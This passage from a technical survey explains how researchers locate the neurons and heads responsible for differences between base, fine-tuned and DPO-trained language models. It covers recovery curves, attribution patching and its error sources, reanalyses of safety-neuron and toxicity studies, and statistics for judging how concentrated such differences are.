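There may also be several sufficient sets. In the toy example, A, C and D work, and so do B, C and D. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found something similar when it used two rankings of neurons to make a model refuse harmful requests. The rankings shared only a small fraction of their top neurons, yet both sets produced refusals, while a random set matched by layer did not. Since both sets worked, it would be a mistake to call either one "the" refusal neurons.

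For the same reason, the smallest sufficient set can leave out units that carry the behavior. In the toy example, three units suffice but four carry the behavior, so an engineer who wanted to remove it completely would have to deal with both A and B.

### The safety-neuron study

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew recovery curves for a difference in safety. They trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations between people and AI assistants, then with DPO on pairs of responses labeled for harmlessness. This gave them base, SFT and DPO versions of each model.

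To rank the neurons, they had the SFT model answer 200 prompts and then ran both the SFT and the DPO model over the same answers. Each neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between its two activations:

change score = √( average over all answer tokens of (SFT activation − DPO activation)² )

The average covered about 40,000 tokens. Because the differences are squared, a large change on a few tokens can outweigh a small change everywhere. A neuron whose activation differs by 0.05 on every token scores 0.05, while one that differs by 1 on one token in a hundred scores 0.1. The score ignores the direction of the change and the strength of the pattern the neuron adds to the residual stream, so it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on safety.

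Because the patching had to work for whole answers, Chen and colleagues repeated it for every token. They ran the DPO model on the text so far and saved the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the recipient on the same text with those activations in place and added its next token to the text. The DPO model therefore supplied only activations, and the patched recipient generated every token of the answer.

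Chen and colleagues patched increasing numbers of neurons and scored the answers with a cost model, where a lower score means a safer answer. Safety improved gradually. They report that with about 20,000 neurons patched, the SFT models recovered over 90% of the DPO models' safety, so they used the top 20,000 in their other experiments. That is 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

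Their published scores make it possible to recompute recovery as a share of the gap. For Llama-2 on Beavertails, a set of questions for testing safety, the SFT model scored −2.4, the patched model −12.0 and the DPO model −11.8. The patch therefore closed 9.6 / 9.4, or 102%, of the gap. The same calculation for the other models and test sets gives a more mixed picture:

| Recipient | Beavertails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
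| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 SFT | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral SFT | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma SFT | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| Llama-2 base | 67% | 64% | 67% | 81% |
| Mistral base | 66% | 62% | 132% | 101% |
| Gemma base | 63% | 64% | 46% | 74% |

Only three of the twelve SFT results reach 90%. The claim of over 90% may come from dividing the patched score by the DPO score without first subtracting the unpatched score from both. On Beavertails, that calculation gives at least 92% for all three models, but it also gives 60% for the Gemma SFT model before any patching. The abstract of a later version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, extends the claim to "various red-teaming benchmarks". The 2024 scores don't support this if recovery means the share of the gap closed.

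The cutoff of 20,000 may also slightly inflate the Beavertails results, because Chen and colleagues chose it by looking at the Beavertails curve, though the ranking came from a separate dataset. They didn't use the other three test sets for the ranking or the cutoff. Recovery was mostly lower on those sets, but they may also be harder.

### Changing the ranking

Recovery from the base models is lower for a fairly simple reason. The gap between base and DPO includes everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, but the ranking compares only SFT with DPO. Chen and colleagues tried other rankings on Llama-2, always keeping the top 20,000 neurons. Recomputed as shares of the Beavertails gap, the results are:

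| Models compared for the ranking | Text they read | Recovery from SFT | Recovery from base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT and DPO | SFT model's answers | 102% | 67% |
| SFT and DPO | DPO model's answers | 100% | 72% |
| Base and DPO | Base model's answers | 84% | 90% |
| Base and DPO | DPO model's answers | 87% | 81% |
| SFT and DPO | Prompts, all tokens | 73% | 46% |
| SFT and DPO | Prompts, last token | 95% | 28% |

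When the base model is the recipient, ranking neurons by the difference between base and DPO raises recovery from 67% to 90% with the same number of neurons. With the original ranking, someone studying the base model would have concluded that 20,000 neurons fall well short. For both recipients, recovery was highest when the ranking compared the recipient with the DPO model on the recipient's own answers. This makes sense because the activations on those answers are close to the ones the patch replaces.

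### How much the random neurons prove

Patching random sets of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect on safety. Chen and colleagues also patched later blocks of the ranking, 20,000 neurons at a time, and the effect fell off quickly. The patch did little damage elsewhere. In the SFT models, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 0.1.

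However, the random sets are a weaker control than they look, because most neurons barely changed. In Llama-2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, and the lowest score in the top 20,000 was about 0.035. A random neuron's activation is therefore likely to be nearly the same in both models, so copying it does almost nothing. The comparison shows that not just any 20,000 neurons would work, but we can't tell from it whether the selected neurons matter for any reason beyond having changed most. A stricter control might disturb the same neurons by the same amount in random directions.

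Random neurons were much more useful for prediction than for patching. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from neuron activations whether the model was about to write something harmful. It was right 79.4% of the time on average with 1,500 safety neurons, and 78.8% with 1,500 random neurons matched by layer. The information was therefore available almost anywhere in the network, so how well a neuron predicts a behavior would be a poor guide to whether to patch it.

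### What the training method settled in advance

Both training stages used (IA)³, a method that freezes the original weights and learns only multipliers for chosen activations. Chen and colleagues applied it to the MLPs alone, where it learned one multiplier per neuron. Llama-2 needed 352,256 multipliers, about 0.005% of the model's parameter count. They chose (IA)³ because it leaves each neuron's weights unchanged and so presumably preserves the neuron's meaning.

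It also means that the attention heads' weights are identical in all three versions. Copying every neuron's rescaled activation would make the recipient function exactly like the DPO model, so the curve had to reach 100%. The study could measure how many MLP neurons were needed, but not whether safety training acts mainly on MLPs, because the setup confined the weight changes to them. Ordinary fine-tuning could also change attention weights, and the number of neurons needed might be larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

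### Is 20,000 neurons sparse?

Chen and colleagues call the safety neurons sparse, which seems reasonable as a share of all neurons. But there are still 20,000 of them, nearly as many as in two full MLP layers of Llama-2, and nobody could check that many one by one. Looking at individual neurons didn't help much either. When they examined which words the top neurons promote, Chen and colleagues found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

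The study used the same cutoff of 20,000 neurons for every model, so Gemma's share is lower than Llama-2's (2.9% versus 5.7%) only because Gemma has more neurons. The lower share isn't evidence that the difference is sparser in Gemma. At that cutoff, Gemma's recovery on Beavertails was still 81%. If its curve keeps rising, its k90 is above 20,000, and we can't tell from these numbers whether its share would be above or below Llama-2's.

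Other studies give very different figures for similar behaviors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that safety neurons made up under 1% of all parameters. This percentage isn't comparable to Chen and colleagues' because Zhao, Zhang and colleagues counted something different, and they switched neurons off within one model, which tests necessity rather than sufficiency. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a model change its answer after feedback, also within one model. The top 5,000 neurons recovered 63–85% of the effect, while random sets recovered almost none. The curve stops short of 90%, so its k90 is unknown.

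My reading of the safety-neuron result would be too strong if it were simply "local", and "diffuse" would be wrong too.

The scores show only that, in Llama-2, 20,000 of the 352,256 MLP neurons are enough to close the gap between SFT and DPO on two of the four test sets. With a better ranking, far fewer might be enough.

### The unit sets the count

Because a count depends on the size of the unit (two attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B are also 64 heads), it should come with its share of the total. For whole layers the share is the same in either unit, but for scattered sets it is not:

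| Set patched in Llama-3.1-8B | MLP layers involved (of 32) | Neurons (of 458,752) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three whole MLP layers | 3 (9.4%) | 43,008 (9.4%) |
| One neuron in every layer | 32 (100%) | 32 (0.007%) |
| 625 neurons in every layer | 32 (100%) | 20,000 (4.4%) |

The second set is by far the most local of the three by neuron count, but it is as spread out across layers as a set can be. The safety neurons resemble the third set, since in Llama-2 and Mistral they lie across many layers, with more in the deeper ones. The 17 heads that repaired the medical model make up 2.2% of its heads but could lie in up to eight of its 28 layers.

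Patching a whole layer copies the neurons that matter along with thousands that don't, and some of those may work against the behavior. A curve over layers can therefore rise quickly without showing that most of each layer is involved. With small units, the ranking has many more chances to put a useless neuron ahead of a useful one, which raises k90.

Researchers can also patch directions in the activations instead of whole components. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering or skip that step. They trained it on math problems with the reasoning switched off, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. They built an eight-dimensional subspace at each layer, mostly from the directions that separate the original model's two modes, and swapped that part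 of the activations between the original and trained models while the models generated text.

Replacing the trained model's values along eight of 4,096 directions with the original model's removed 75% of the gain, and the reverse exchange gave the original model a considerable fraction of it. Zhu and colleagues chose these directions using only the original model, so they couldn't have fitted them to the gap. Any head or neuron in the network can write to these directions, so the change could come from a handful of components or from thousands.

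## Estimating contributions with gradients and projections

Ranking units by effect takes one patching run per unit, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Testing each token position separately takes even more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

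Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if an activation changed very slightly.

### From a patch to a gradient

Suppose a component's activation on some prompt is a_R in the recipient and a_S in the source. Let F(a) be the recipient's score when that component's activation is set to a and the later layers compute as usual. Patching the component measures

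effect = F(a_S) − F(a_R)

If F were a straight line, the effect would be the distance moved times the slope. Attribution patching treats F as if it were one, using the slope at the recipient's own activation:

attribution score = (a_S − a_R) · ∇F(a_R)

The gradient ∇F is a single slope for a neuron. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so its gradient is a list of slopes, and the dot product multiplies each difference by its slope and adds up the results. If a neuron's activation is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the fine-tuned one, and the slope is 3 logits per unit, its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 logits, or an estimated 15% of a 10-logit gap.

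The source runs forward once on the prompt, and the recipient runs forward once and backward once. The single backward pass computes the slopes for every activation. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, Nanda assumes that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is roughly four forward passes. He estimates a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. For the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the method replaces 458,752 runs per prompt with the equivalent of about four.

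The gradient can also come from the source. The score then estimates the effect of putting the recipient's activation into the source, which tests whether the source's behavior depends on that component. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) defines both versions of the score, though its source and recipient are two inputs rather than two networks, and uses the scores to find attention heads that drive particular features.

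The method needs a behavior score with a useful gradient. Accuracy doesn't have one, because a tiny change in an activation almost never flips an answer. KL divergence from the model's own unpatched output also fails, because it is at its minimum before any patch and its gradient there is zero (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). Measuring the recipient's divergence from the source avoids this problem, because the two models already differ.

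### Where the straight line fails

Gradient estimates are often inaccurate for attention. If only one attention score changes, the head's weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose the score is −6 in the base model and +2 in the fine-tuned one, so the weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88. The curve is almost flat at −6, so the slope there predicts a rise of only 0.02. The slope at +2 predicts a rise of 0.84, close to the actual 0.88. A researcher who took gradients only in the base model would miss this head.

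Kramár and colleagues found this kind of miss in Pythia-12B. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries or keys (the vectors a head compares to get its attention scores) whose patches changed attention a lot. Their fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

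Kramár and colleagues also describe how gradient estimates can miss a component because its effects cancel. Suppose a component adds 5 logits directly and removes 4 through a later layer, for a true effect of +1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0. To reduce these misses, they recompute the estimate several times, setting a different layer's gradient to zero each time, and average the absolute values.

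Large changes in activations make the estimates less accurate even without saturation. Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 small and found good agreement for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor agreement for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. The method should therefore work better for light fine-tuning, which changes activations only slightly, than for training that changes the model heavily.

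Most of the error seems to come from how later layers respond to the patch (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). When Zhang and Wang corrected only for the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

The scores also miss interactions between components, because each one estimates the effect of changing a single component while the others keep the recipient's values. In the earlier toy example, C and D closed 40% of the gap together but neither closed any of it alone, so both would score zero even if their separate effects were estimated perfectly.

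### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the real effects. Across three tasks, however, ranking connections by their estimated effects worked better overall than a slower patching-based search at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified.

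Zhang and Wang tested 14 pairs of models and tasks. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Task | Models tested | Error on the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out which person received something | 5 | 15–22% |
| Choosing a larger number | 4 | 7–44% |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% |

The error depended more on the task than on the model's size. On the first task, it was 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for GPT-2. The method also underestimated one GPT-2 head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true rank was 7th. In a recovery curve built on that ranking, this useful head would enter 20 places late.

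The accuracy of these estimates can differ sharply between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the largest positive estimate was for changes to direction words, but the effect measured by actual patching was negative.

All these measurements compare different inputs to a single model. They show that errors can be large, but they don't give an error rate for comparisons between two models. A researcher who compares two models should therefore check the estimates by patching a sample of components.

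### Better estimates and exact checks

Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the path from a_R to a_S instead of the slope at the start. In the attention example, averaging the slopes at −5, −3, −1 and +1 predicts a rise of 0.89, and the true rise is 0.88. Even a single slope taken at the midpoint improves the estimate a lot. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives that, on suitably balanced sets of prompts, a starting-point estimate has about twice the error of a midpoint estimate, with the opposite sign.

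With ten steps per head, integrated gradients cut Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 error on the first task from 18% to 3%, but cut the error on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B only from 52% to 41%. They estimate that the method would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. That is hard to justify for single heads, since the method takes ten backward passes per head and an exact patch takes one forward pass. Their own correction, which adds a curvature term, is hard to justify for the same reason, since by their count it takes two backward passes per head.

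Integrated gradients makes more sense when all the neurons in a layer move together. Ten backward passes then cover every neuron, and with enough steps the neurons' shares add up to the effect of patching the whole layer.

A few exact patches can also improve the estimates for components that were not patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign. They patched a sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the rest. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to patch the highest-scoring components. When they learned a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, the error in average effects on factual recall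 fell by 75–79%.

Nanda recommends using the scores as a search heuristic and then actually patching the top components. This reveals inflated scores but misses important components that scored too low to be checked. For those, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect among them. Even with a tight bound, a thousand remaining components with effects of 0.1% each could together close the whole gap, so it is worth also patching all the remaining components at once.

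### Attribution curves and recovery curves

An attribution curve plots the running total of components' estimated shares of the gap, with the components ranked by share. It can look just like a recovery curve, but computing it doesn't involve patching components jointly. The two curves match only if the estimates are accurate and the components' effects are additive.

Nanda explains that attribution scores can be added within a layer but not across layers. When a neuron acts through a head in a later layer, both get credit for the same path, so the attribution curve counts it twice. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee that patching components together will work.

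Negative shares make the curve harder to read. Suppose three components have shares of +60%, +50% and −10%. Their running total, in that order, is 60%, 110% and 100%. A recovery curve follows the same path if the effects add and the score can rise above the source's. If the score is accuracy and the source already answers every prompt correctly, the recovery curve can't go above 100%, so the two curves differ when the second component is added.

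Researchers can divide the running total by the sum of all shares (the signed total), by the sum of the positive ones, or by the sum of their absolute values:

| Total used | After one component | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed (100) | 60% | 110% | 100% |
| Positive only (110) | 55% | 100% | left out |
| Absolute (120) | 50% | 92% | 100% |

When there are many small contributions, the choice of total can determine whether the difference looks concentrated or distributed. Suppose ten components contribute +10% each, 500 contribute +1% each and 500 contribute −1% each. The signed total is 100%, and the curve first reaches 90% after nine components, then climbs to 600% before the negative contributions bring it back to 100%. Reaching 90% takes 450 components if we divide by the positive total and 900 if we divide by the absolute total.

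If the effects add, patching the ten large components closes the gap exactly, so a small sufficient set exists whichever total is used. The absolute total measures how much training moved the components, including movements that cancel. That is reasonable to measure, but it isn't the number of components needed to close the gap. Errors in the estimates also increase the absolute total, making the difference look more spread out. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the signed total is close to zero and percentages of it become unstable.

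The same choice arises when averaging over prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that they don't miss a component that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others. This is sensible for a search, but a component that adds 1 logit on half the prompts and removes 1 on the other half gets an average absolute contribution of 1, even though it contributes nothing to the average gap.

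### How DPO reduces toxicity

Andrew Lee and colleagues suggested in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO makes a model less toxic by dampening a few "toxic" MLP neurons, which push the output toward offensive words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) and concluded that it was incomplete.

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They then had the models continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a separate classifier scored how likely each continuation was to be toxic. DPO lowered the average score from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25.

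To estimate each neuron's contribution, they used a toxicity probe. This is a simple classifier, trained on the final-layer residual stream, that finds the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic comments. They measured how far DPO moved each neuron's addition to the residual stream along the probe direction:

fall in toxic projection = (activation × pattern before DPO − activation × pattern after DPO) · probe direction

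The probe direction, scaled to length 1, replaces the gradient used in attribution patching. The two would be equal if the behavior score were the toxic projection of the final residual stream and the neuron's output did not affect the outputs of later layers. This estimate requires no backward pass, but it omits every indirect effect the neuron has through later layers.

By this measure, the toxic projection fell after DPO for 52–58% of the neurons in each model and rose for the rest. Yang and colleagues interpret this as DPO balancing opposing shifts across all the MLP neurons. But a split this close to half is weak evidence that the effect is spread out. If DPO changed 100 neurons in a way that mattered and shifted all the others slightly at random, the projection would still fall for about half the neurons. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's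 activation shifted and how toxic its pattern was (at most 0.004).

The patching results are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues set the chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, computed over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Each neuron had one fixed value, whereas the safety-neuron study copied a fresh value at every token. Fixing an activation can itself change behavior, and setting the same neurons to their average values before DPO would show how much.

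They first patched the 256 neurons whose patterns aligned best with the toxic direction. They then divided the neurons that had lowered their projection into four groups, depending on whether the pattern was toxic or anti-toxic (pointing away from the toxic direction) and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. They patched these groups cumulatively. As a check, they also patched all the neurons that had raised their projection. Recomputed as recovery fractions from their toxicity scores, the results are:

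| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 most aligned with toxicity | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Toxic pattern, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus toxic, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive (all four groups) | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
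| All neurons that raised their projection | −92% | −16% | −81% | −33% |

The 256 toxic-aligned neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, so dampening them can't be the main mechanism in any of the four models. Yang and colleagues also patched a stricter selection, the 3 to 59 neurons per model whose patterns promoted recognizably toxic words, and recovered less of the reduction (0.4–20%).

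Patching all four groups closes most or all of the gap. Recovery exceeds 100% in two models, as expected when patching copies the changes that lower toxicity and leaves out those that raise it. For example, contributions of +60, +50 and −10 sum to 100, but the first two alone sum to 110. (An appendix gives Mistral's toxicity score after DPO as 0.221 rather than 0.191, which would raise its recovery from 117% to 129%.) Yang and colleagues chose the groups and scored the patches on the same prompts, so recovery on new prompts could be lower.

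The two kinds of curve diverge widely for Llama. The four groups contribute roughly equally to the fall in toxic projection, so an attribution curve would rise by about a quarter with each group. The joint patches reach 3%, 12%, 41% and 85%. This may be partly because the score depends on which words the model writes, and these may not change until several groups are patched together.

The effects don't add up across the two halves either. If they did, and if those neurons accounted for the whole difference, the last two rows would sum to 100% for each model. They sum to about 29%, 70%, 12% and 84%. Some of the rise in toxicity in the last row may also come from damage to the model, at least in GPT-2 Medium, where the log perplexity rose from 3.08 to 6.05.

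Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without using any activations from the trained models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. The resulting toxicity scores matched DPO's in Llama and were lower in the other three models. This shows that a small, widely spread change can reproduce the effect, but it doesn't rule out that a concentrated change could too.

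### Choosing neurons by meaning

The 256 neurons were chosen for what they write, regardless of how much patching them would change the behavior. Patching them tests whether DPO works by dampening the neurons that write toxic content. A negative result is good evidence against that mechanism, but patching some other small set of neurons might still reproduce the change in behavior.

A neuron could lower toxicity by changing the input to a later attention head, even if its own output is unrelated to offensive language. In the safety-neuron study, the neurons that restored safe behavior promoted food words and closing brackets.

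Patching a larger set of neurons can recover less of the gap than patching a smaller one. In Mistral, patching the group of about 71,000 neurons with toxic patterns and positive activations recovered 2% of the gap, while patching the 256 toxic-aligned neurons recovered 16%. Yang and colleagues picked the 256 without regard to activation sign or to how DPO changed them, so they are not simply a subset of the larger group. Since the choice of neurons can matter more than their number, a set chosen by measured effect might recover even more than the 256 did.

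To find such a set, one would rank neurons by attribution score, check the top neurons' effects exactly, and then patch increasingly large groups together on new prompts. The published patches give only loose upper limits on its size. In GPT-2 Medium, patching about 33,000 of the 98,304 neurons recovers 98% of the gap. In Llama, patching about 239,000 neurons recovers only 85%, although a smaller set that leaves out unhelpful neurons might recover more.

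## Reducing a curve to a number

A recovery curve can have hundreds of points, so researchers usually reduce it to one number, often k90, to make it easy to compare many pairs of models in a table. But two reasonable summary measures can rank the same two curves in opposite orders.

Two invented profiles show how. Each divides a gap among ten components, with shares in percent:

- P: 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2
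- Q: 30, 30, 30, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1

Assume that the shares add, so that the recovery curve is simply their running total:

| Components patched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Q | 30 | 60 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

P has one dominant component and then a gradual decline. Q has three equal components and very little after them. Which is more concentrated depends on the statistic:

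| Statistic | P | Q | More concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k50 | 1 | 2 | P |
| k90 | 5 | 3 | Q |
| k95 | 8 | 6 | Q |
| Share of the top component | 50% | 30% | P |
| Share of the top three | 80% | 90% | Q |
| Area under the curve | 0.805 | 0.806 | nearly equal |
| Gini coefficient | 0.610 | 0.612 | nearly equal |
| Participation ratio | 3.26 | 3.68 | P |
| Exponential of the entropy | 4.90 | 4.49 | Q |

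### Thresholds and top-k shares

A threshold count such as k90 is the number of components needed to reach a fixed recovery, while a top-k share is the recovery from a fixed number of components. Each depends on only one point on the curve. Changing P's first two shares from 50% and 20% to 40% and 30%, for example, would leave its k90 at 5 and its top-three share at 80%.

Threshold counts are also unstable where the curve is flat. Suppose a new set of prompts lowers recovery by 3 percentage points at every k. P now recovers 87% with five components, 89% with six and 91% with seven, so its k90 rises from 5 to 7. Q's k90 rises from 3 to 5. P's k50 rises from 1 to 2, so k50 no longer separates the two profiles.

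The shift in k90 is roughly the error divided by the share that each component near the threshold contributes. P's components near the threshold contribute 2 points each, so a 3-point error adds two components to k90. In a model where thousands of neurons contribute 0.01 points each, the same error would add about 300 neurons.

### The area under the curve

The area under the recovery curve uses every point, so nobody has to pick a threshold. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a single model responsible for a task, uses the area for this reason. It measures recovery with ten sizes of circuit, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. It also reports the area between the curve and full recovery. The two areas add up to 1 unless recovery goes above 100%. Overshoot increases the first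 area but counts as an error in the second. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports the same two areas.

The drawback is that the curve's shape at small sizes barely affects the area, although that is where local and diffuse differences can be told apart. If one curve rises in a straight line to 100% at 0.1% of the components and another does so at 1%, the second difference needs ten times as many components, but the areas are 0.9995 and 0.995. Plotting size on a logarithmic scale would separate them, but the area would then depend on the smallest size tested.

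Mueller and colleagues designed these areas to compare methods of finding circuits rather than the circuits themselves. Like k90, the area depends on the ranking, so the areas for two pairs of models are comparable only if the ranking worked equally well for both.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is closely related. It is 0 when all components contribute equally and approaches 1 when one component contributes everything. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula, with the n shares sorted from smallest to largest:

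Gini = 1 − 2 × sum over i of [ share i × (n − i + ½) / n ]

For additive, non-negative shares ranked by size, this equals twice the area under the recovery curve, minus 1. P's area of 0.805 gives 0.61. Reporting both numbers for such a profile therefore adds no information.

Very different profiles can have the same Gini coefficient, which makes fixed cutoffs risky. P and Q, for example, have nearly the same coefficient. Liu and Gastwirth (2020), in *On the capacity of the Gini*, point out that other common summaries of inequality have the same weakness. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits a model's activations into subspaces and patches them one at a time. It treats a Gini coefficient above 0.6 as good because, in its example, one subspace then had a much larger effect than all the others. Q's coefficient is also above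 0.6, but Q has three equal contributors.

### Effective numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to say how many species live in a forest where a few are common and most are rare. Their solution is the effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same value of a chosen index. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that this number, and not the index itself, is what people mean by diversity. For components, two effective numbers are in common use:

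participation ratio = 1 / (sum of squared shares)

entropy count = exp( − sum of share × ln share )

The squared shares of P are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, two of 0.0025 and five of 0.0004. They add up to 0.307, and 1 / 0.307 = 3.26. By this measure, the gap is as distributed as if about 3.26 equal components had produced it.

The participation ratio squares each share, so large shares dominate it. P's top component supplies 81% of the sum of squares and its five smallest supply less than 1%, so those five barely affect the ratio. The entropy count gives small shares more influence. The same five components account for 10% of the gap but a quarter of P's entropy. According to Jost, the entropy count is the only effective number that weights each share in proportion to its size, without favoring small or large shares.

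Both belong to a family with one adjustable setting, q:

effective number of order q = (sum of shares^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0 the formula counts the components with a non-zero share, and at q = 2 it gives the participation ratio. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but it approaches the entropy count as q approaches 1. As q grows without limit, it approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

| q | P | Q |
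| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 3.33 |

The two columns swap rank near q = 1.4. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, recommend plotting the effective number against q instead of picking one value of q, because such crossings are frequent. In a survey of seabed animals at 16 sites off Norway, the plots crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

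*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which measures how narrowly a learned feature affects a model's vocabulary, calculates entropy differently. It first converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which works even when some scores are negative but makes the result depend on the units. At the default setting, P's count would be 1.0 if someone entered the shares as percentages (50, 20, 10 and so on) and 9.9 if they entered them as fractions (0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and so on).

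### Which statistics need additive, non-negative shares

Threshold counts, top-k recovery and the area can be computed directly from a curve measured by patching components jointly. The Gini coefficient and the effective numbers require a share for each component, and shares describe joint recovery only if the components' effects add. In the earlier toy example, dividing each single-patch effect by the sum of those effects gives A and B a share of one half each, C and D a share of zero, and an effective number of 2, even though patching A and B together closes only 60% of the gap.

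Some of these measures fail when shares are negative. A threshold count still works if it is defined as the first k at which the curve crosses the threshold, and an area or top-k share is still meaningful, though it may exceed 100%. The entropy count is undefined, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The participation ratio can be computed, but shares of +150% and −50% give 0.4, or less than half a component. Hurley and Rickard avoid the issue by using magnitudes, which has the same drawback as dividing by the absolute total.

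### What a good sparsity measure should do

Hurley and Rickard tested 15 measures of sparsity against six criteria, four of which come from work on the distribution of wealth. Three of the six bear directly on components:

- Robin Hood: moving some share from a large component to a smaller one, without reversing their order, should lower sparsity.
- Cloning: adding an exact copy of the whole set of components should leave sparsity unchanged.
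- Babies: adding components that contribute nothing should raise sparsity.

The other three concern multiplying every component by a constant, adding a constant to every component, and letting one component grow without limit. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. A simple and popular alternative, the number of components below a fixed cutoff, met only one, Babies.

This is a good argument for the Gini coefficient if one accepts the criteria, but two of them, Cloning and Babies, are questionable for counting components. Cloning P gives 20 components, with a k90 of 10 and a participation ratio of 6.5. An engineer who has to repair them one by one has twice as much work, yet the Gini coefficient stays at 0.610. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning somewhat controversial. Jost instead requires that the count double when every species is cut into two equal groups. Leinster and Cobbold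 require that adding an absent species change nothing, which contradicts Babies.

The table below illustrates this disagreement with two successive changes to P: adding 990 heads that have no effect, then moving 10% of the gap onto those heads in equal shares.

| Statistic | P alone | With 990 idle heads | With 10% of the gap spread over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| k90 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
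| k95 | 8 | 8 | 505 |
| Participation ratio | 3.26 | 3.26 | 4.02 |
| Entropy count | 4.90 | 4.90 | 11.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.610 | 0.996 | 0.895 |

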